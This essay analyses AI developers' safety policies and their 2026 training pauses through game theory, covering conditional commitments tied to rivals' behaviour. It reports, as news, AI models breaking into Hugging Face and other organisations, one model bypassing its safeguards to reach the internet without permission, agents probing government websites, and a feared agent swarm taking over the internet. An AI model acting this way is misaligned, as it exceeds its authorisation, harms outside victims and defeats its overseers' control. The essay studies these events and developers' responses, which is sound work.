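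The 174 participants, mostly students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, were in groups of four, seven or ten but didn't know who else was in theirs. In each decision, they could take a sure sum of between €1.50 and €15 or choose a gamble that paid €15 if enough of the others also chose it, and nothing otherwise. The gamble required a third, two thirds or all of the others to join in, depending on the decision. For comparison, the experiment also included a lottery with a two-thirds chance of €15. Participants learned the results only after all 40 decisions.

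Heinemann and colleagues measured how much people valued a gamble that depended on others by finding the sure sum at which each person gave it up. Most participants preferred the gamble to the lottery when it depended on a third of the others, but preferred the lottery when the gamble depended on two thirds.

People who avoided risk in the lottery also tended to avoid depending on others, but in the AI race, willingness to take risks did not predict people's choices. One possible reason is that people rely on their general attitudes when they know nothing about the others and respond to what the others do once they can see it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The later paper *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) develops a method for separating a dislike of depending on other people's decisions from a dislike of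 risk or of unknown probabilities.

Heinemann and colleagues found that, for most participants, a simple rule from the theory of global games was close to the best response to what the others did. The rule is to assume that every possible number of other participants joining in is equally likely. In a group of ten where the gamble succeeds only if seven take part, at least six of the other nine have to join, which happens in four of the ten equally likely cases. The chance of success is therefore 40%, and a risk-neutral participant should gamble only if the sure sum is below €6. A developer that knows nothing about its rivals' intentions could apply the same rule without modelling any of them.

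The participants' estimates were less accurate. Heinemann and colleagues inferred from the participants' choices that most people underestimated the chance of success when only a third of the others had to join, and overestimated it when two thirds or all of them did. If executives make the same mistake, they will overestimate the chance that a safety agreement succeeds when it needs every company to stay, and underestimate it when the agreement needs only a few. But executives have more than €15 at stake, have advisers, and know something about who their rivals are, so they may judge this better than students do.

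## What AI developers' written policies say about rivals

Anthropic has made a promise that takes effect only if every relevant competitor is careful, the kind of promise that participants in Frankfurt and Barcelona misjudged. It appears in the company's *safety framework*, a published policy stating which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's framework also has a clause about competitors. These clauses are the closest either company has come to publishing a strategy, but both companies knew that rivals, regulators and investors would read them.

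### How a promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, it implicitly required the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than it could put the necessary safety procedures in place. This requirement applied regardless of what competitors were doing. In the running example, a developer that kept such a promise would choose Careful against any rival. But Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and it did so in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise and included an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

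Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. The policy explains this change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

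This is best-response reasoning, and it matches the running example, where a developer that is Careful alone gets 0. But Anthropic also claims that the world would be worse off if it fell behind. That is true only if its presence at the frontier makes the technology safer, which any developer could believe about itself. If two rivals both believe it, each will conclude that stopping alone would be irresponsible.

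GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second justification for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high capability threshold, because doing so could have led to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. The timing doesn't favour either account, because a maximiser in that position would have a motive to drop the rule before it had to obey it, and a satisficer about to miss its target might lower the target.

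An earlier revision is easier to classify. In 2024, Anthropic finished a set of safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its next policy extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had made its teams prioritize frequent over thorough testing. Under Cyert and March's rule, Anthropic would have adjusted its target only in response to its own results, moving the deadline by three days at most. Doubling the interval looks more like a judgement about how much each round of testing was worth.

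The current policy is also meant to prevent a problem that critics of satisficing fear, which is that targets will gradually be lowered. Anthropic publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals and grades itself on them. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, but says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it failed to reach them.

### Anthropic's three clauses about competitors

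Two of the three clauses apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if models would normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the speed means an 81-fold improvement in a year.

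| Situation | Evidence about competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
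| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

When Anthropic is far ahead, it gives up little by being Careful because it has no close rival to respond to. The promise lapses when Anthropic loses that lead, as rational choice would predict. Anthropic also promises to behave like a conditional developer when every competitor has strong safety measures. This condition is difficult to meet because Anthropic must be confident about all its competitors at once. Suppose there are four relevant competitors and Anthropic is 90% sure that each has strong safety measures. If those judgements are independent, it is only 66% sure that all four do, just below the two-thirds threshold in the running example. To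 be 90% sure of all four, it would have to be about 97% sure of each.

The same commitments can also be read as targets that depend on peers. When all competitors are careful, Anthropic aims to be at least as safe as they are. If one competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic compares itself with that competitor instead of the industry average, so the comparison can only raise its target. Anthropic promises to copy the safeguard only if doing so is not too burdensome, so the decision still involves some calculation.

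The three clauses depend on what competitors can build and what safeguards they have, and none mentions competitors' goals. A developer determined to win the race would therefore be treated as a careful competitor if it had excellent safeguards. A satisficer that looked only at results would write such clauses, but so would a maximiser that knew it could never verify anyone's intentions.

Neither of the clauses that can require a delay applies if Anthropic can't tell how careful its close competitors are. If two developers had this same policy and both preferred to be careful together, but each lacked strong evidence about the other, neither policy would require a delay. A rule that required a delay unless there was strong evidence that a competitor was racing would also be conditional, but it would require a delay when evidence was missing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the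 information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the clauses don't cover.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true. A company that expects to cross the threshold soon may be about to have a highly capable model, so its obligations depend on its competitors.

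Under version 3.4, those obligations probably did not include a delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, and the leading American developers are closer to one another than that. With rivals that close, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else would soon have such a model. The policy doesn't define "soon". If it means within a year, Anthropic would need strong evidence about the safeguards of both Chinese and American developers before it had to match them. The training delay Anthropic announced at the end of the month therefore seems to have gone beyond what these clauses required.

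### Who decides and what outsiders learn

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*. Marginal risk here refers to the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger because other companies' models already create so much of it.

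Anthropic must also publish more when it uses this argument to justify going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must then explain what the company knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how this affected its assessment, and why it is better to continue. They must also describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This rule discourages Anthropic from using its rivals as an excuse without disclosing it. The company can still redact details to protect intellectual property or public safety.

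If a report on a highly capable model leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the appendix on competitors doesn't require Anthropic to announce whether it believes one of the three situations applies, so a rival hoping to rely on these commitments might not know when they were in effect.

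A rival also has to keep up with the revisions. A published rule makes a developer more predictable, but less so if the developer keeps changing the conditions that trigger it. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last clarified that AI progress at a constant pace would not cross the research threshold, even if it would have slowed without automation. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing acceleration. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the change.

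Anthropic also recommends that companies whose models can automate research protect those models against the strongest attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. This would make one of the most demanding safeguards less burdensome and so raise the payoff when all developers are Careful.

### OpenAI's permission to relax

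In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks in the outside world have changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than its rival's. The clause identifies the decision-maker only as "we" and does not commit OpenAI to publishing its evidence about the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

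The clause can reasonably be defended as a best response. Suppose a safeguard blocks misuse that would do 10 units of harm, but has drawbacks the developer weighs as equal to 4. If 70% of the people it blocks can do the same thing with a rival's unprotected model, it prevents only 3 units of harm, so a developer weighing the two would drop it. OpenAI's clause is stricter, because dropping the safeguard would still add 3 units of harm, and the clause allows this only if OpenAI considers the increase negligible.

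The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself rather than its users. Suppose a rival's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the two risks are independent, a developer that lets its own model's risk rise from 1% to 5% increases the total risk from about 6% to almost 10%. The rival's recklessness would make the developer's own precautions less useful only under an assumption like that of Abraham and colleagues, that a second racer adds nothing to the danger.

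On the bounded account, the clause lets a company lower a target towards its peers' level but not all the way. If OpenAI gradually shortened its testing towards that of a less careful rival, it would still always test for longer than the rival, and each cut might seem too small to increase the overall risk meaningfully. The public acknowledgement is the best protection against this, because announcing one reduction after another would embarrass a company.

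Neither reading requires OpenAI to know what its rival wants. The trigger is a release, which everyone can see, although it is harder to judge whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. By acting only after a release, OpenAI avoids relaxing its own safeguards out of mistaken fear, which is how caution breaks down in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

### Why the two policies have clauses about rivals

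Anthropic added its appendix on competitors ten months after OpenAI published its clause, but the differences between the two suggest that Anthropic did not copy the idea. The appendix does not use OpenAI's four conditions. It mainly describes when Anthropic would have to be more careful because its competitors are careful, while OpenAI's clause describes when OpenAI could be less careful because a competitor has been careless. A company that copied a respected rival to look legitimate would probably have stayed closer to the original.

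Regulation accounts for other similarities. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that explains how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. That document uses legal thresholds based on computing power that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Laws may well make the companies' compliance documents alike, but both companies put their clauses about rivals in the policies they write for themselves.

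The companies' clauses are most likely similar because each would fall behind if it alone were Careful, so each wants to be able to respond to what the others do. This doesn't require either company to have calculated the best policy. An exception is easy to write and could be valuable later, and a company could see that without ever estimating how its rivals would react. The similarity would be better evidence of copying if a developer had adopted a clause that made no sense for it, such as a promise about what it would do with a large lead even though it was far behind.

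### What leaders say about pausing together

Executives have said publicly that they would slow down if others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer it and it would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to achieve.

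Both men's answers, taken literally, were those of conditional developers. But the answers are weak evidence of their intentions, because a committed racer would have good reason to reply the same way. Neither man would have to act on his answer unless every competitor stopped, and the question left out the uncertainty about rivals that makes the choice hard.

Amodei's remark about enforcement is more informative. If all developers had the payoffs of the original running example, none would gain by breaking an agreement that the others kept, so they would need only to be confident in one another. Enforcement is necessary if some of them would gain. Amodei may therefore think that at least one competitor is a committed racer, or that he can't rule it out. In November he went further and argued that only a law could ensure that most companies complied, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause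 and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Fudenberg and Koh use a model to show why conditional restraint can fail even among developers that mean what they say. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. As the more advanced firm's technology improves, the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits stays the same or rises. Let $\pi(t_i,t_j)$ be a firm's profit when its own technology is at level $t_i$ and its rival's is at $t_j$. If both are at level $t$, a firm wants to continue even if its rival stops when

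$$D_i \log \pi(t,t) > \lambda(t),$$

where the left side is the percentage growth in profit from improving its own technology and $\lambda(t)$ is the rate at which disaster strikes. For example, if another month of progress would raise future profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the risk is higher than the gain, it prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too.

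If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk equals the gain, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With faster but imperfect monitoring, each firm would like to stop only after confirming that its rival has. Anthropic promises to match its competitors once it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. This promise has the same drawback, because if two developers both made it, each could be waiting for the other.

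The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational. In a version of the model where both firms would prefer to stop together, each thinks the other might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race forever, and when it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. In the intermediate case, better monitoring can make things worse at first, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other. The model may exaggerate these dangers for AI developers, since its firms can never restart, whereas a real developer can pause for a few weeks and resume if nobody follows.

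### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns prospective investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter. Even a short delay could therefore be expensive, since six weeks is almost a quarter of that six-month period.

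Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however well its business does. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. Commitments like these make it more dangerous to fall behind. In the running example, if the payoff for being Careful against a Fast rival were −2 instead of 0, a developer would have to be 80% sure that its rival would be Careful before being Careful itself, up from 67%.

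Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in its rivals' safety, however careful it is itself, and this supports its claim to want restraint across the industry.

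These warnings may reveal little about Anthropic's intentions. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Investors may sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers have reason to include anything that could happen. A warning that safety "could" slow the company also doesn't show how much delay its executives would accept. Anthropic benefits from appearing willing to be careful but held back by its competitors, since safety-minded employees can take this as a sign of good intentions and investors can take it as a sign that the company won't sacrifice too much. Thezvi thought the prospectus downplayed both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

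Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold for automated research is also hard to interpret. GovAI explains that the old policy gave the company a reason to avoid such a declaration, because it could have forced a pause. By November the consequences were milder, and investors might have welcomed the news. According to thezvi, the business plan in the prospectus depends on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic made the declaration only after the incentive against it had weakened, but the technology had also advanced considerably since February, which could alone explain the timing.

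## What AI developers did in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to pause development if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. By November, it was delaying its next model without waiting for any of them. Between those months, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training, and executives who had feuded for years publicly agreed that the industry should slow down.

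### From the June offer to the August pauses

Anthropic made its offer in a report on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the report's statement that slowing the technology, if possible, "would likely be a good thing". Anthropic had filed to go public three days earlier, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Scientific American reported that the company planned to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

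Anthropic had already held back one model without such an agreement. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead.

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for the ability to slow AI development so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but neither announced a training pause until August.

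KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their own AI models in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took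 unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work.

### Agreement in September, and a second failure

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down. He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian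 states. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to giving evaluators this access.

The essay appeared on 12 September at 10 a.m. Eastern time. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI, endorsed it after an hour, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after two and a half, and Hassabis of Google DeepMind after nine. Musk had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown. Within days, Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also said the company needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

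On 15 September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

By 25 September, OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard reports that an internal model had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The Press Trust of India dated this incident to 20 September, but the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed government websites. On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over the unauthorised behaviour described at the start.

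The next day, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Meta signed it too. Zuckerberg could do so without changing his position because none of those steps requires a company to slow down.

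### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining of Anthropic's next model would start at least six weeks late. Anthropic had raised the standard it required before training a new generation of models and had not yet met it. Amodei said the delay was not prompted by a security or safety incident, or by any credible concern that one had happened. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

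Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which Amodei conceded would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones probably delays its work only slightly. If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one does, they lose a little over two days of work at the new speed, because they can still use the older model during the wait. Amodei wants Congress to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. On the same assumption, researchers would lose 10 to 15 days. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research,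 and the company decides what counts as safety research.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, starting with whether people can still monitor what its models do.

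OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If $q_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word that actually came next, its perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word a 25% probability has a perplexity of 4, while one that gives each 50% has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the essay does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

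### Did the companies react to failures or to rivals?

| Decision | The company's own failures | Latest training pause a rival had announced | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Breach disclosed 28 days earlier | None | Two weeks of some training, and a longer hold on its largest run |
| Anthropic's August pause | Breaches disclosed 32 days earlier | OpenAI's, 13 days earlier | Several weeks of some training, 150 engineers and new features |
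| OpenAI's September pause | Unauthorised internet access 5 days earlier | Anthropic's, 25 days earlier | "Real competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in the model itself | Anthropic's, 28 days earlier | The planned October release |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, first disclosed on 26 October | None behind the decision, according to Amodei | OpenAI's, about a month earlier | At least six weeks |

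Four of these five decisions followed the company's own failures, as problem-driven search predicts. OpenAI's responses also grew, as Cyert and March would expect. It first stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and when a model later got past its safeguards, the company stopped nearly everything involving its most capable models. Anthropic's exit criteria look like satisficing, since a team worked on security until it met them and then went back to building products. But rational choice also predicts more caution after a failure, so the pauses are weak evidence for one account over the other.

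The endorsements of 12 September are a better test because they gave each company news of its rivals' intentions. If they had persuaded each company that the others wanted restraint, a rational conditional developer should have slowed down soon afterwards. Instead, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI announced its broad pause only after an incident of its own. This favours the bounded account only slightly, because a company could endorse restraint without committing to it.

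Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment is the clearest case of one company following another. A conditional developer would make such a promise, but a committed racer could also have made it to avoid looking worse than Anthropic. Altman matched the part of Amodei's plan that was easiest to announce. Thezvi later complained that both companies gave evaluators less access than they had promised.

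The August pauses are an even weaker case of matching. Anthropic disclosed its pause 13 days after OpenAI disclosed one, but said the pause had lasted several weeks. If that meant three weeks, it began around 10 August, before OpenAI had announced anything. Both companies had the same kind of accident in the same month, and each may have paused in response to its own.

OpenAI complained in a November essay that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and gave its September pause as an example. In the running example, a developer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to be Careful should be Fast unless its payoff for being Fast alone has dropped from 3 to 2 or less. A model that had just escaped its controls might well have reduced OpenAI's payoff that much. OpenAI's executives may instead have paused because the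 model had failed, and given little thought to their rivals until they had to describe what they had lost by pausing.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to explain purely as a response to failure. The company says it raised its target first and fell short as a result. Cyert and March's rule cannot explain that rise, because the most recent safety results at Anthropic and at its competitors were bad, and both sets of results would have lowered the target. Amodei's stated fear that AI was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe, which is reasoning about future harm, better explains the higher target.

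The summer's incidents may still have influenced the decision, because a company can truthfully say that no new incident caused a delay even if older ones had changed its idea of what was safe. Amodei had argued in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and Anthropic had disclosed three breaches of its own by then.

The delay also differed from the June offer, which had depended on what every competitor did. The delay was short, which may explain the difference. Suppose a developer that is Careful alone gets a payoff of 1.5 for a brief delay, instead of 0. To choose Careful, it then needs to be only 33% sure that its rival will too, compared with 67% in the original game. A developer could therefore refuse to stop alone but still accept a six-week delay alone.

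The way the companies presented their measures is better evidence that they think about their rivals' reactions. Anthropic describes its commitment on evaluators as part of an effort to get others to follow, and OpenAI says it published its perplexity figures, although they are competitively sensitive, to help establish a shared measure. The managers Montgomery and colleagues studied rarely considered their rivals' reactions. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, publishing capabilities can make closely matched competitors race harder, so OpenAI's choice may be dangerous.

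### Other reasons to slow down, or to say so

In September, Connor Martin wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the developers saw their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down without some assurance about the other. If assurance would be enough, their situation is an assurance game instead. He also thought their plans to sell shares discouraged restraint, and AI stocks did fall after the September statements.

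Public listings might instead have encouraged Anthropic to advertise its caution. It published its June offer days after filing to go public and its November essay 11 days after trading began. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares jumped on the news, and they closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI. But a month earlier, the prospectus had already told investors about a pretraining delay. Tech Trenches also points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The price rise is therefore poor evidence that investors rewarded the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, put off its own listing in September, with Altman saying that it had too much safety work to do.

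A more serious charge is *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by supporting rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing it through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei believed what they said. On 12 September 2026, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was another attempt at regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

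By that standard, OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's pretraining delay are evidence against the charge, since no law required either. They don't disprove it, because a company that expected to gain a lot from regulation might accept a few weeks' delay to make its case more convincing.

In September, Amodei replied that Anthropic has long argued for regulation even though this brings accusations of hype and regulatory capture. In November he proposed that the law apply only to frontier companies and that states remain free to go further. He also wanted companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause. OpenAI wrote in its essay that it wants an industry in which many companies can succeed. Critics can point to a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. One of its leading lobbyists promised to revise the draft, partly over whether federal rules would override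 state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the charge of regulatory capture fits badly, because real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the public is openly debating AI and mostly distrusts the industry.

One of Amodei's proposals, a compulsory wait before using a much more capable model for research, would first restrict whichever company had the best model. It would be an odd request from a leading company that only wanted to hold back smaller firms, but it would make sense for one that feared a rival's sudden breakthrough. A company can also sincerely fear the technology and still prefer rules that benefit it.

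Employees may have had more influence than investors or regulators. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result of the July letter. A popular AI commentator who writes as Roon celebrated the pauses as a possible success for the letter but hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning shortly before Amodei's September essay. A company that recruits people by promising to act responsibly risks losing them when its models break into other companies. The letter may have made executives readier to stop once something had gone wrong, though it doesn't fully explain the timing of the pauses.

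Every company had the same political reason to act in September. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. The breaches also had outside victims, who might sue or warn customers away. Companies under the same pressure would have made similar statements on the same day even if none had cared what the others did.

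### The pauses that nobody announced

All this evidence comes from decisions that companies chose to disclose. Suppose a developer has ten serious incidents in a year and pauses after five of them, but discloses only those five. Outsiders would conclude that it always pauses when something goes wrong. They might also think it is more careful than a company that had ten incidents, disclosed them all and paused after six.

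Some incidents stay hidden for months. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this on 18 September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta's Muse broke into another company during testing, which Meta attributed to a misconfiguration. KTVU mentions no training pause in response to either incident. Perhaps Google and Meta found a small fix that met their targets, or judged the danger lower, or paused without saying so.

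Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing what executives discussed, which options they rejected, and whether anyone asked what a rival would do. The most useful records would come from meetings where a company considered a pause and decided against it. A decision based on the model having passed its tests would support the bounded account, while one based on an estimate of how quickly competitors would catch up would support rational choice. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether companies keep their safety commitments and to report incidents. These evaluators might eventually see such records if developers give them the access they have promised.
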